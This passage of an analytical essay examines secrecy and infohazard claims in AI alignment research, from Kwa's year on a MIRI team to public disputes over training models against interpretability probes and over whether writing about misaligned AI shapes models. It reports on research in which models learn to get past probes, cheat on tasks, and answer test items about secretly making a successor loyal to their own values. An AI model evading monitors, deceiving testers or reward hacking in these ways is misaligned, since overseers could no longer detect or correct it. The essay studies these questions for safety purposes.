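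### Kwa's year on a MIRI team

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is more specific than Taylor's account about how secrecy affected a research direction. Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, on a small team that Soares mentored. Two LessWrong users interviewed him in writing, and some of his colleagues later joined in.

Soares didn't share most of his detailed ideas with the team, because he thought the ideas were close to insights that would advance capabilities. According to Kwa, Soares saw some benefit in sharing them, but thought that good researchers could manage without them and that this team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk.

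The team began by trying to understand the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities may at some point extend to new situations better than its alignment does. Soares, who was Kwa's mentor, had explanations for why this would happen. Kwa said he might or might not believe them, and he hadn't heard some of them because of the secrecy. He could work on the problem and form his own view from what he knew, but he couldn't check all of Soares's reasons.

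The team also found it hard to share its own work. Members understood that they needed Soares's approval to share his ideas and could share their own as they saw fit. But they had joined largely to learn how Soares thought, so almost anything they came up with was partly based on his ideas. Before telling an outsider about an insight, they would have needed a long conversation about which earlier ideas it came from. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything.

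They worried that a way of thinking useful for both alignment and capabilities would spread through alignment researchers to OpenAI. When a reader called this an extraordinary thing to believe, Kwa gave some rough guesses. He put the chance that the way of thinking was useful at 15 percent. If it was useful, he thought it had a 15 percent chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50 percent chance if they talked to lots of people without publishing. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 2 percent in the first case and 7.5 percent in the second. Earlier in the project he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45 percent, which would triple both results.

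On those numbers some caution made sense, because a group with little chance of success can do more harm than good even if its ideas are unlikely to help anyone else. But the team's caution also delayed useful criticism. When they eventually talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems with their work and their reasons for doing it that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that their ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists to promise many easy discoveries. Kwa later estimated that talking to lots of people would have added about 5 percentage points to the risk, so talking to one careful critic would presumably have added much less.

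Kwa came to think the team should have worked openly until it started to get impressive results, and then become secretive. He doubted that a breakthrough would arrive all at once, so the team would have had time to change its rules. This policy suits a project that first has to find out whether it has any good ideas, but it works less well if the initial ideas are the dangerous part, as Soares may have believed about his own.

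Soares replied that the team's rules were looser than Kwa had thought. He said he had made the secrecy agreement with Vivek Hebbar, who had asked him to mentor the group, and that the others were supposed to follow Hebbar's judgement rather than his own. He had tried to explain this to the whole team but conceded that they might not have understood. Kwa also corrected an earlier comment, saying that Soares had insisted on approval in only a couple of cases and that the team usually preferred to ask. The team may therefore have kept more secret than it had to. Soares added that he only thought it possible that he had ideas that could speed up capabilities, and that most ideas don't work.

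Kwa's colleagues didn't all share his view. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the secrecy requirements "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. Peter Barnett placed his own view between Kwa's and Gillen's. Gillen and Barnett both agreed with Kwa that the project had made disappointing progress on alignment.

Hazard claims accounted for only part of the team's silence. Kwa said he kept many disagreements to himself because Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood. A leader can discourage objections this way without ever mentioning infohazards, and an outsider who saw only that nobody objected might wrongly blame the secrecy.

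The interviewers had heard related complaints from other former MIRI employees, such as having to build one part of a project without knowing what it was for. Kwa had heard them too, though he said his team was different because it had to find its own problems. One interviewer said his conversations about changing MIRI had all involved so much confidentiality that he couldn't be confident which changes would help. In *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, an outside critic called MIRI's secrecy understandable but also complained that, for some subjects, nobody outside really knew what MIRI had tried or what had failed.

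### Self-censorship on LessWrong

Researchers can abandon a line of research because they worry about hazards, even if nobody tells them to. Another researcher with MIRI funding said that its nondisclosure policy had no direct effect on them and that they published the vast majority of their work, but that they didn't pursue anything they thought would increase the risk from AI. This person felt no pressure from MIRI, and their account is good evidence that the policy left some researchers free to publish. It also describes research that never happened because of a private judgement that nobody else could correct.

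One LessWrong user thought that many people on the forum avoided sharing ideas that might advance AI capabilities. The user described an imaginary place where people avoid saying "Risky" things, then revealed that it was LessWrong. In this account, nobody in authority enforced the silence, but people scolded those who broke it and occasionally warned a researcher against a project because its results might be risky. More often, someone dropped a line of thought mid-discussion because it was leading somewhere they felt they shouldn't go.

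According to the same user, people avoided mentioning even published papers that they thought were big advances, or saying what they thought general AI would require, because they didn't want to draw attention to either. A researcher who relies on the forum to follow the field may therefore miss such a paper and spend months on a safety method that it has already made obsolete.

The user supported some secrecy, and said they would never publish the design of a powerful general AI. They wanted people to write code and run experiments without publishing the results, and to form groups that could discuss capabilities in private. They also suggested letting authors hide a post from people who weren't logged in or hadn't earned enough points on the forum.

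The post has obvious weaknesses as evidence of self-censorship. The user didn't name any of the researchers who had received warnings or link to any of the conversations, so readers can't judge whether a warning was sensible or whether it stopped the project. The only commenter complained that the title was misleading because the post was just about whether to discuss capabilities on LessWrong, a complaint that neither confirms nor contradicts the user's description.

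*Commentless downvoting is not a good way to fight infohazards* is a hobbyist's complaint about readers who silently downvoted a question about whether to publish a program. The program tested whether language models can reason about cause and effect by generating diagrams of causes along with questions about them. The hobbyist couldn't tell whether the readers saw a danger or just disliked the question, so the complaint is weaker evidence of suppression than it first appears.

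One reader pointed out that the question had been up for only a few hours on a weekend and that the response was positive overall, with a score of 10 from five votes. Another had skimmed it and didn't have much to say. A third gave the kind of answer the author had wanted, saying that publishing such work was plausibly better than not doing it, though it would be best to show it to a closed group of researchers first. This reader also suggested adding a note asking people not to use the work to advance capabilities.

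The author eventually got useful advice, and nobody established that any of the downvotes were about a hazard. The author also claimed that people often silence work they dislike by falsely calling it an infohazard, but gave no examples.

### How much the accounts can establish

The best-supported claim in these accounts is that people at MIRI gave hazards as a reason for not sharing information, even with colleagues. Taylor and Kwa both report this from experience, and Soares discussed the terms of secrecy on Kwa's team without denying the secrecy. The evidence for the rule against asking about projects and for the discouraged blog post comes mostly from Taylor. She named no one and quoted no message when she described the blog post incident, so readers have only her side of the conversation.

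Nobody can use these accounts to estimate how often this happened. People with complaints have more reason to write than people who were content, which would make the problem look more common than it was. The silence of people who are afraid or still bound by secrecy would have the opposite effect. Taylor said that fear had kept her from posting much about her experiences for years, and that she wrote partly because readers had welcomed the former Leverage member's account. Most of the testimony also concerns a single organisation at a time when it mainly did research.

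Memory is another problem, especially for conversations. Taylor wrote her account about four years after the events, while Kwa gave his during his last weeks at MIRI, when his colleagues could correct him. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* had described exchanges with Yudkowsky and another person at MIRI from around 2016 to 2018. In January 2026 the commenter looked up the old messages, found that they had misremembered important details, and told readers to treat the recollections as unreliable. Taylor may have remembered much better, but readers have no messages from 2017 to compare with her account.

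The accounts contain the least information about motive. A leader might tell a researcher not to ask because they sincerely fear a leak or because they want to avoid criticism. People also struggle with unclear limits in fields unrelated to MIRI's research. According to *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post about work on biological threats in the effective altruism community, even senior professionals disagree about what counts as an infohazard, and junior people find it hard to learn what they may say. That confusion could discourage good questions even if nobody wants to protect an agenda.

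In Kwa's case, secrecy did keep criticism away from a weak project, but it is hard to see what Soares gained from that. He recalls that he agreed to mentor the team only grudgingly and was reluctant to give it much of his time. Kwa and his colleagues had invested far more in the project and would have benefited from hearing sooner that it wasn't working.

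## Two hazard claims argued in public: training on model internals and writing about misaligned AI

Kwa's team heard its most useful criticism late, partly because few outsiders knew what it was working on. In two more recent disputes, people who thought certain work was dangerous gave their reasons in public. One is about whether developers should train AI systems with tools that read the systems' internal workings. The other is about whether writing about misaligned AI helps create it.

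### The worry about training on model internals

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the activity inside a language model and estimates, for example, whether the model is lying. Developers can use one to check a finished model or, during training, to penalise the model whenever the probe flags a lie. The model may then stop lying, or it may keep lying in ways the probe misses. Developers can't tell which from the probe's score, because it will be low in both cases.

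This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. If a school pays its teachers by the results of one exam, the results may improve without the pupils learning more, and the school needs a different exam to check whether they have. Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in 2022, in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In March 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". He wanted developers to train only on a model's final output and use the tools only to detect misbehavior.

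The spillover objection to interpretability is that the research might make models more capable. Mowshowitz worries instead that developers could lose their means of catching a dangerous model, however capable it is. The word "forbidden" sounds like a hazard label, but he gave his reason, so anyone could look for cases where it doesn't apply.

### Goodfire's proposal and its critics

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, Tom McGrath proposed a much larger role for interpretability in training. McGrath is chief scientist of Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and had just announced $150 million in new funding. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. McGrath wanted them to see what a model would learn from each example and choose which parts to keep. For instance, a model trained on maths solutions written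 in pirate slang learns both the maths and the slang, and Goodfire would like to keep only the maths.

McGrath accepted that naive training against a probe fails in the way critics expect, but said that fairly simple changes had held up in Goodfire's experiments. In response to the fear that interpretability would stop being an independent check, he suggested training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools have to use little compute because developers run them constantly, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. He acknowledged that the two sets of tools may share assumptions and so fail together, and that every such solution was hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used it on one of the most advanced models.

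Satya Benson asked LessWrong readers that month whether Goodfire was managing the risk properly. One reader was reminded of a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Another said that choosing among the things a model learns is safe only if developers understand all of them, because training pressure will otherwise move into the parts they don't understand.

McGrath answered a different critic in a discussion of Goodfire's funding on *themanxloiner's shortform*. The critic expected the company to make interpretability harder by training against whatever measurements were available. McGrath replied that he would endorse the method for a frontier model only if somebody found a strong way to keep the training and testing tools separate. The critic called this a substantial update and supported research to measure how large the effects are.

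The critic still doubted that Goodfire should do that research, citing its commercial interests and agreements that stopped employees from criticising it. McGrath called the concern fair and said such agreements were no longer in the company's default paperwork. He declined to rule out leading AI companies as customers, because Goodfire might want to sell them harmless monitoring tools or a training method that had passed all its tests. By then they were arguing about whether to trust one company. Distrust of Goodfire is a reason for someone else to check its results, but it doesn't show that the method is dangerous.

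### Studying a method and using it

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to Goodfire's critics in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, also in February. He didn't know whether using these methods in frontier models would do more good than harm, and thought people should study them for that reason. Model internals might help developers specify what is hard to judge from behaviour, such as whether a model acted well only because it detected that it was being watched. He pointed out that all training rewards an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and saw no basic reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals.

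A commenter answered that training on behaviour differs from training on internals because developers who train only on behaviour can still look inside the model for a hidden problem. If they train on the internals too, they may have nowhere left to look. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many kinds of measurement, and that one may keep working after another has failed. Researchers can measure how often that happens.

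Opposing the research itself requires the further premise that studying the method makes frontier companies likely to use it before anyone knows whether it is safe. Nanda thought this unlikely in the near future because it would be "a massive pain" to change the companies' highly optimised training systems. When a commenter asked why a simple version would need complicated changes, Nanda conceded that a simple version would be only fairly annoying to add, but he still expected companies to avoid the trouble unless they had much to gain. The reply was that the changes would take a few days at most.

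Nanda's concession weakens his case a little, because the easier a method is to adopt, the less time researchers have to find its faults. The commenter who raised the problem of hidden internals also thought companies put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because they would use a method that appeared to fix bad behaviour unless somebody had already shown that it only hid the behaviour. Nanda said that an outsider could easily produce such a demonstration and that he would probably ask one of the researchers he mentors to do it. If the commenter is right about companies, the field needs more research on how these methods fail before anyone starts selling them.

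Several people proposed rules narrower than a ban. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* would let developers train on interpretability tools if they did no capabilities training during or after that training, ran their safety evaluations on the model from before it, and made that earlier model just as available as the later one. Byrnes agreed with Mowshowitz about straightforward uses in language models, but thought an AI with separate systems for beliefs and desires might avoid the obvious failure. On 13 February, after a discussion with Rhys Gould, he added a correction describing a way that even this design could go wrong.

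### What the tests found

Goodfire published its first test in *Features as Rewards*. The researchers trained probes to find factual claims in the answers of Google's language model Gemma-3-12B-IT, and to judge whether the claims were false and whether the model had corrected them well. They then trained the model with rewards based on the probes' outputs, running the probes on an unchanged copy of the model. On 999 test prompts, the trained model and its checking system together produced 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model.

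Most of that improvement came from the checking system. The drop in the model's tendency to make things up accounted for about 10 of the 58 percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer as the model wrote it, which kept later claims from building on earlier mistakes. The untrained model got much of this benefit too. The probes worked equally well on the trained model, which is more important for the dispute. Goodfire called this result "only a first data point".

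In July 2026 a researcher at Aether, an AI safety group, compared this result with others in *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*. Goodfire's model could easily find an honest answer, since it could state what it knew and admit what it didn't. Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful text that a probe failed to flag, so no honest answer could earn the reward. Those models learned to get past some kinds of probe but not others. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four models on coding tasks where cheating was possible. With suitable settings, the models stayed honest and passed as many tests as models that had no reason to cheat. But some general deception probes became much less accurate during ordinary training that used no probe, so avoiding the forbidden technique doesn't guarantee that a probe will keep working.

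The Aether researcher wanted to keep a rule, and credited the best version to Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under that version, developers may train against some measures of alignment if they reserve other, dissimilar measures for checking. The researcher's group was still studying how often different measures fail together. The rule is clear in principle but will be hard to apply until someone knows this for frontier models.

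### How writing about misaligned AI might shape a model

The second hazard claim is that writing about misaligned AI, even to warn against it, could help produce it. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some of that text, including novels, news reports and research papers, describes AI systems that lie, seek power or resist shutdown. When developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant, it has to infer how such an assistant would behave, and it may draw partly on those descriptions.

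In March 2025, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, drew attention to this possibility in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). He asked researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale and, if the results were encouraging, get a large developer to try them. A commenter suggested fine-tuning a small model (training it further) on gloomy writing about AI to see whether it became more misaligned. Turner thought similar evidence already existed and was more interested in what would happen if researchers scattered such writing through the much larger body of text that a model learns from first.

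Later in 2025, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. Training on documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad removed the wider misalignment. This supports the proposed mechanism, but it concerns how a model interprets its own cheating and does not show that alignment papers cause harm.

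### The pretraining experiment

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran much the kind of experiment Turner had wanted. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each, and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary data. Another got data with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. The other two got ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

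The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. One question asks a model how it would design its successor. The model can give the successor its developers' goals, or pretend to do so while secretly making the successor loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, so that they could test whether any effect carried over to those questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before any training to be a helpful assistant.

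| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned examples had a large effect that carried over, but the effect of adding misaligned ones was modest and didn't. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned answer half the time, so the 51 percent could mean it had no preference. Removing AI text made a clearer difference, but the filter took out nearly all discussion of AI, including neutral news and text about evil computers in films, so the result doesn't show how much of the change came from research on alignment. The test also measured choices between written options, and a model might behave differently on a real task.

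The team then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given documents about well-behaved AI chose misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary data. The model given documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, though other ways of adding such documents did leave a lasting increase in misaligned answers.

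Further training may not remove the effect permanently. In a summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers report that after more training on harmless material, the models drifted back towards their earlier rates of misalignment, and those trained on extra text about misaligned AI became more misaligned. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* takes up the same hypothesis and examines this kind of training at a late stage of building a model.

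### Whether authors should write less

Kokotajlo agreed with Turner's post but asked him in the comments to say prominently that people had not necessarily been wrong to write about misaligned AI. He expected some readers to use the post to blame those who worry about AI for the problem they had warned about. Turner at first thought such a statement would be too defensive. He then added a notice telling readers to change how AI is trained and leave human conversations alone, and said that self-censorship wouldn't make much difference among trillions of other tokens.

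The pretraining experiment supports him about individual authors. It used about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about badly behaved AI. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, an author would need to write more than 400,000 essays of 10,000 words to match that. Frontier developers use far more text than this experiment did, so one essay would be an even smaller share of their training data. A popular story that inspires thousands of others could have more influence, and a whole field writes more than one person does, but a researcher who cancels a single paper for this reason gains almost nothing.

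Turner accepted that public discussion would do some harm if the effect proved strong and developers did nothing about it, but he guessed that the risk was still worth discussing. Another commenter, Martin Randall, argued that the writing could have been a mistake only if text about misalignment were the one dangerous part of otherwise safe data. In that case, he said, *2001: A Space Odyssey* had already made the data unsafe. His argument treats the problem as all or nothing, but more text might make it somewhat worse. Randall was right, though, that developers need to hear about the danger before they can fix their data.

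In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, AI Futures Project accepts the basic idea but doubts that it has much effect on real models. It gives two reasons, both about an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on the worrying documents. Fine-tuning influences a model more than mixing the same documents into the rest of its training data, and the resulting tendency to cheat dropped sharply after any later training that addressed behaviour. The group has an interest in the answer because it publishes scenarios about misaligned AI, including *AI 2027*, on which Tice and colleagues based the question about designing a successor. Readers can still check both reasons, and the drift after further training is evidence against the second.

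Another argument is that small models could understate the problem. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks the problem may become much worse once models see themselves as superhuman AI, because most writing about superhuman AI is more negative than writing about chatbots.

Developers have remedies that don't depend on authors. They can filter their training data, but this requires finding the relevant text, and the filter in the pretraining experiment flagged about 9 percent of the main dataset. Adding examples of well-behaved AI worked better than filtering and lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points. Adding them only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit. Worried website owners can also try to block the programs that collect text for AI companies, as one of Turner's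 readers suggested, so that people can still read a discussion but models are less likely to learn from it. None of these remedies is certain to work on frontier models, but each would hinder alignment research much less than silence would.

### How far the claim could reach

If people accepted the claim without limits, it could cover most discussion of how alignment fails. A paper showing that a model deceived its testers adds to the text about deceptive AI, and so does a news report about an accident or a criticism of a company's safety plans. The claim would also cover Turner's warning, which had to describe misaligned AI to explain the risk. It would rule out the experiment that found adding good examples works better than removing bad ones, because Tice and colleagues generated millions of documents about badly behaved AI for it and released their data.

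The rule would also favour optimistic conclusions, because researchers could publish arguments that a method will produce safe AI but not arguments that it will produce deceptive AI. If a colleague found a flaw in the safety case for the lead's own work on AI critics, the lead could call the written objection bad training data. The research would then look safer because nobody had published its problems.

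Someone who takes the worry seriously can avoid this by saying how much text would matter, in what form, and what developers could do about it. The objection might then apply to releasing millions of stories about treacherous AI without a label developers could use to filter them out, but it would hardly apply to a technical paper on deception.

### Why opponents could answer, and whether "forbidden" stopped anyone

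In both disputes, people could describe the danger without making it much worse. Readers can't work out how to build a stronger model from the fact that a model might fool a probe, and developers who know that training text shapes behaviour can choose better text. The team with an unpublished way to cut training costs by nine-tenths couldn't discuss its idea as freely, because even a rough description might help a competitor. The two disputes therefore show that some hazard claims can be debated in public, but not that all claims about real hazards can be.

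The open debate led McGrath's critic to change their mind about the value of the research, Byrnes to find a fault in his own proposal, and Turner to add a warning against misusing his post. Because opponents knew the reason for the concern, they could suggest ways to address it instead of having to choose between banning the work and ignoring the danger. The researcher with the planning project might have offered to leave out one experiment or let someone else check the results, but the lead had never said which part was dangerous.

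Calling the method "forbidden" did not stop research on it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) cited Mowshowitz's phrase and studied the method. Nanda noted that he, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and the safety group FAR had all worked in the area. *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* describes rewarding a model for internal features connected with reasoning, a use closer to improving capabilities than to detecting lies. Goodfire later began selling Silico, which its site advertises as "the first platform for intentional model design", for $1,000 a month per user, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. In that interview, Goodfire's chief technology officer named training techniques that he thinks people should avoid.

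The label may still have discouraged people with less money or standing. When Goodfire announced a trial version of Silico in July 2026, people on Twitter quickly accused the company of building the forbidden technique, and the Aether researcher complained that the phrase had become an automatic response. Nanda had said in February that he was "pretty scared of tabooing" promising research because of untested assumptions. A company with $150 million can withstand such accusations more easily than a student choosing a first project, and a count of published papers would not include the work of a student who had been put off the subject.

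## How to tell hazard management from protecting an agenda

### Millidge's four conditions

People could argue about probes and training text because those who were worried gave their reasons. When a leader withholds the reasons, colleagues need another way to judge whether the leader is managing a danger or protecting an agenda. They could agree in advance on what anyone making a hazard claim has to show. In his 2023 essay, Beren Millidge said he would accept a claim only with strong evidence that the idea advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also required that the idea work on real systems at scale, be new to machine learning researchers, and have no value for safety.

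The unpublished method that cuts training costs by 90% is a good test of these conditions, because almost everyone in alignment would withhold it. It easily counts as a large capabilities gain, but so would many other results, since half of all NeurIPS papers beat the median by definition. This condition therefore mostly rules out trivial tricks.

Evidence at scale is harder to get because a small team can't afford to train one of the most advanced models. It would have to ask a large AI company for computing power, and those companies are the ones it least wants to tell. A successful test would also leave the team with working code, which is more dangerous if stolen than a rough idea. Millidge's condition can therefore require the experiment that people fear. He had a good reason for the condition, since a team that never tests its ideas will treat all of them as powerful. The team could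 try the method on small models of several sizes and see whether the saving shrinks as the models get larger. That wouldn't meet Millidge's condition, but it could justify a few months of silence, which needs less evidence than a permanent ban.

Novelty can be hard to check because many papers are publicly available but almost nobody has read them. Two honest people could disagree about whether an idea from a paper with five citations is already known in the field.

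Millidge worded the safety condition in two ways that don't match. He first wrote that there should be no reason to expect the idea to affect safety and capabilities differently, then restated this as the idea being pure capabilities work. An idea that helps both equally would meet the first version and fail the second. Taken strictly, the second version exempts every dual-use idea, including the work on human feedback and interpretability that people argue about. It would even exempt the cheap training method, because safety researchers could use it to train more models for experiments. Comparing an idea's effects on safety and capabilities would make more sense, but would bring back the spillover disagreements that Soares, Christiano and Habryka couldn't settle.

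Someone who knows the idea can still use the four conditions as a checklist, but the researcher who wants to study planning can't, because all four depend on what the idea is.

### Signs that don't require knowing the secret

A colleague who doesn't know the secret can still look at how the leader handles it, for example by checking whether the leader names a type of harm and the people who might cause it. In *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies* (2020), Ben Pace, an administrator of LessWrong, wrote that he knew of only two kinds of information that people working on the worst biological risks agreed to suppress: designs for pathogens that could kill millions, and weaknesses that adversaries are currently attacking. A person can say that a document belongs to either kind without revealing what is in it.

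A user wanted Pace to delete a post criticizing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during the coronavirus outbreak. Pace wasn't sure what harm the user had in mind, so he guessed that the post might go viral and convince people that the CDC was incompetent, and that some of them might later ignore its quarantine advice and die. Once he had written this down, he could compare it with the benefits. He refused to delete the post because he thought the outcome would be severe but far short of an existential catastrophe, and that public criticism during a crisis was a good way to get the CDC to improve before a worse pandemic.

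A commenter objected that the complaint was about the post's factual errors and low standards, but another reader had taken it to be about consequences. If a leader names the harm, colleagues can tell a hazard claim from a complaint about quality, and the author can answer the latter openly.

Colleagues can also check whether the leader asked for the narrowest restriction that would deal with the danger. If someone posted a rough design for a deadly pathogen, Pace would first move the post back to the author's private drafts, talk to them, and introduce them to people who had thought about such decisions. He would remove it permanently if the author seemed not to care about the damage. He also quoted Bostrom's warning about a "norm hazard", the risk that people weaken the habit of telling the truth by making convenient exceptions to it, which is a reason to keep each exception small. A leader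 who stops a whole project when holding back one result would be enough should be able to explain why.

A third sign is whether the leader applies the same test to their own agenda. The lead who blocked the planning project would fail if they never asked whether their work on AI critics could help companies too. Governments have evidently had a similar concern. The National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) lists purposes for which US officials may not classify information, including restraining competition, preventing embarrassment, and hiding inefficiency or administrative error.

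Another question is whether the label covers material that is already public, such as the published papers that people on LessWrong reportedly avoided mentioning. In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work. Its case weakened when a students' encyclopedia turned out to have printed some of the supposedly secret data a few years earlier. The attempt at censorship also led people to conclude that Morland must have been at least partly right.

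Labeling public material as hazardous is sometimes justified, since repeating a fact can draw attention to it. US rules allow agencies to keep leaked information classified. But if the information is more than 25 years old, the official reviewing it must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. A leader who wants colleagues to stop discussing a published paper could likewise describe the damage that further discussion would cause.

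The last sign is whether the lead would remove the label under some condition, such as a set date, a published result or a failed experiment. If the lead can't think of one, the researcher has nothing to look for and no reason to ask again.

Some of these signs have more support than others. Pace's examples support naming the harm and starting with a mild restriction, and US classification rules support describing the damage and setting a date or event for release. Applying the same test to the leader's own agenda is mostly an inference from the spillover disputes, where people made exceptions for work they already favoured. The claim that any of these signs helps distinguish sincere leaders from self-serving ones is also an inference, since none of these sources compares labels that show the signs with labels that don't.

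Even a reliable sign would be weak evidence of motive. As an invented example, suppose 20 percent of leaders who use hazard labels are protecting an agenda. If 80 percent of those leaders refuse to name a harm, but 40 percent of sincere leaders refuse too, there is a 33 percent chance that a leader who refuses is protecting an agenda. The refusal is a reason to ask more questions, but the leader is still probably sincere. Several bad signs may add little evidence, because a frightened person in a hurry could easily show all of them at once. A cynical leader who has read a list of signs can also name a plausible harm and set a date.

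The researcher doesn't need to work out the lead's motive, though. If a label has no end date, the remedy is to set one, whether the lead forgot to or was avoiding it.

### Procedures for appealing a label

In September 2020 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called for the field to agree on an AI infohazard policy. Kosoy thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to decide alone what to publish, and didn't know of any organisation that shared its internal rules. The policy would cover the criteria for publishing a result, whom a researcher can ask for advice, and what to do with a dangerous result, including who may see it and whether anyone may test it in secret. Kosoy offered these as questions and didn't claim to have good answers. When Conjecture published its rules two years later, one reader complained that they described a process but mostly left the judgement about particular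 ideas to the coordinator and project leaders.

In the discussion that followed, Kosoy sketched a rule of thumb for the criteria. Researchers would list the ingredients that AI still needs before it transforms the world, then rate a new result on how much of a missing ingredient it supplies (from "relevant but clearly insufficient" to plausibly a full solution), how practical it is (from an abstract idea to a method people could use), and how surprising it is. Two people who know a result could rate it separately and see where they disagree. If they disagreed about whether it was practical, for example, they would know which experiment to discuss.

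Kosoy also noted that the list of missing ingredients might itself be an infohazard, because it would tell readers what to work on. The guidelines might then have to be secret, which would make them hard to criticise. One commenter doubted that any policy written in advance could work, since new insights are by nature unexpected. They wanted researchers to judge each result on its details, but only after talking to a few senior colleagues, so that the decision wouldn't fall to whoever had the laxest standards. Organisations would still differ, so the one with the laxest standards could publish what the others held back.

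Senior colleagues can catch a reckless decision to publish, but they are less help to someone challenging a label that one of them applied. A group needs an outside reviewer for that, someone it trusts with the withheld content who has no stake in the disputed agenda. The lead could tell the reviewer exactly what the planning project might reveal, and the reviewer could tell the researcher whether the danger justified the restriction. The researcher still wouldn't learn the secret, but the decision would no longer depend on the lead's word alone.

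Written reasons make the reviewer's job easier. The lead could write a full explanation for the reviewer and a vaguer one for the researcher. If another company then published the feared result, the lead couldn't claim that the real worry had always been something else. Writing also helps people notice their own mistakes. Pace had written that he might take down advice on how to escape a quarantine. He later added a note saying the example was less clear than he had thought, because people often give such advice out of distrust of the government.

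A biosecurity debate in the effective altruism community shows how hard it is to persuade people without giving reasons. Some members want governments to stockpile protective equipment against engineered pandemics. One member estimated that high-end respirators for 1 percent of the world's population would cost $40 billion and last about five years. To justify the spending, advocates have to argue that a pandemic could be far worse than any so far and that respirators would work against it. Both arguments involve details they are reluctant to discuss. A mentor of the member who made the estimate said other experts had grown suspicious of policy requests that came without full reasons.

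A biosecurity grantmaker who joined the debate thought infohazards were only one cause of the secrecy. The grantmaker's organisation had also kept quiet because writing things up takes time and because openness could affect its public image and its relationships with future donors. These problems seemed easier to solve. An alignment group could likewise separate hazards from other concerns by putting its reasons in writing. If the lead writes that half the objection is about danger and half about the project's cost, the researcher can respond to the concern about cost immediately.

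An expiry date stops a temporary restriction from becoming permanent by accident. The lead might restrict the planning results for six months, and the restriction would then end unless the lead wrote a new explanation. Similarly, computer security researchers who find a flaw in a company's program usually tell the company first and publish later if it doesn't reply, so that users can protect themselves. Automatic publication would be too risky for an idea that could help cause a catastrophe, but automatic review is much safer. The group could also name an event that triggers an early review, such as another laboratory publishing the same method.

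### Keeping score of past claims

Groups can also check old hazard claims, which would give leaders some of the feedback that Millidge thought they lacked. Suppose a lead labels 20 ideas over two years and says each time that there is an 80 percent chance the idea is both new and effective. The group later searches the literature and finds out, from its own tests or other people's papers, that only five were. It can calculate the lead's Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

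$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The lead's score is 0.49, while someone who had said 25 percent each time would have scored about 0.19. The group would then have good reason to give less weight to the lead's next 80 percent forecast. It would also know something about its false-alarm rate, which it needs for a base-rate calculation like the one that showed how most labels could be wrong.

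Scoring has a serious gap, because nobody can observe the harm that secrecy prevented. A group can score an idea's novelty, its effectiveness and the time before someone else finds it, but may never learn whether publishing it would have brought dangerous AI closer. The group also can't score the secret ideas that stay untested and unpublished, which may include the most dangerous ones. A lead with a poor record on ordinary training tricks could still be right about an idea that nobody else has found.

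### Few reviewers, and what they might miss

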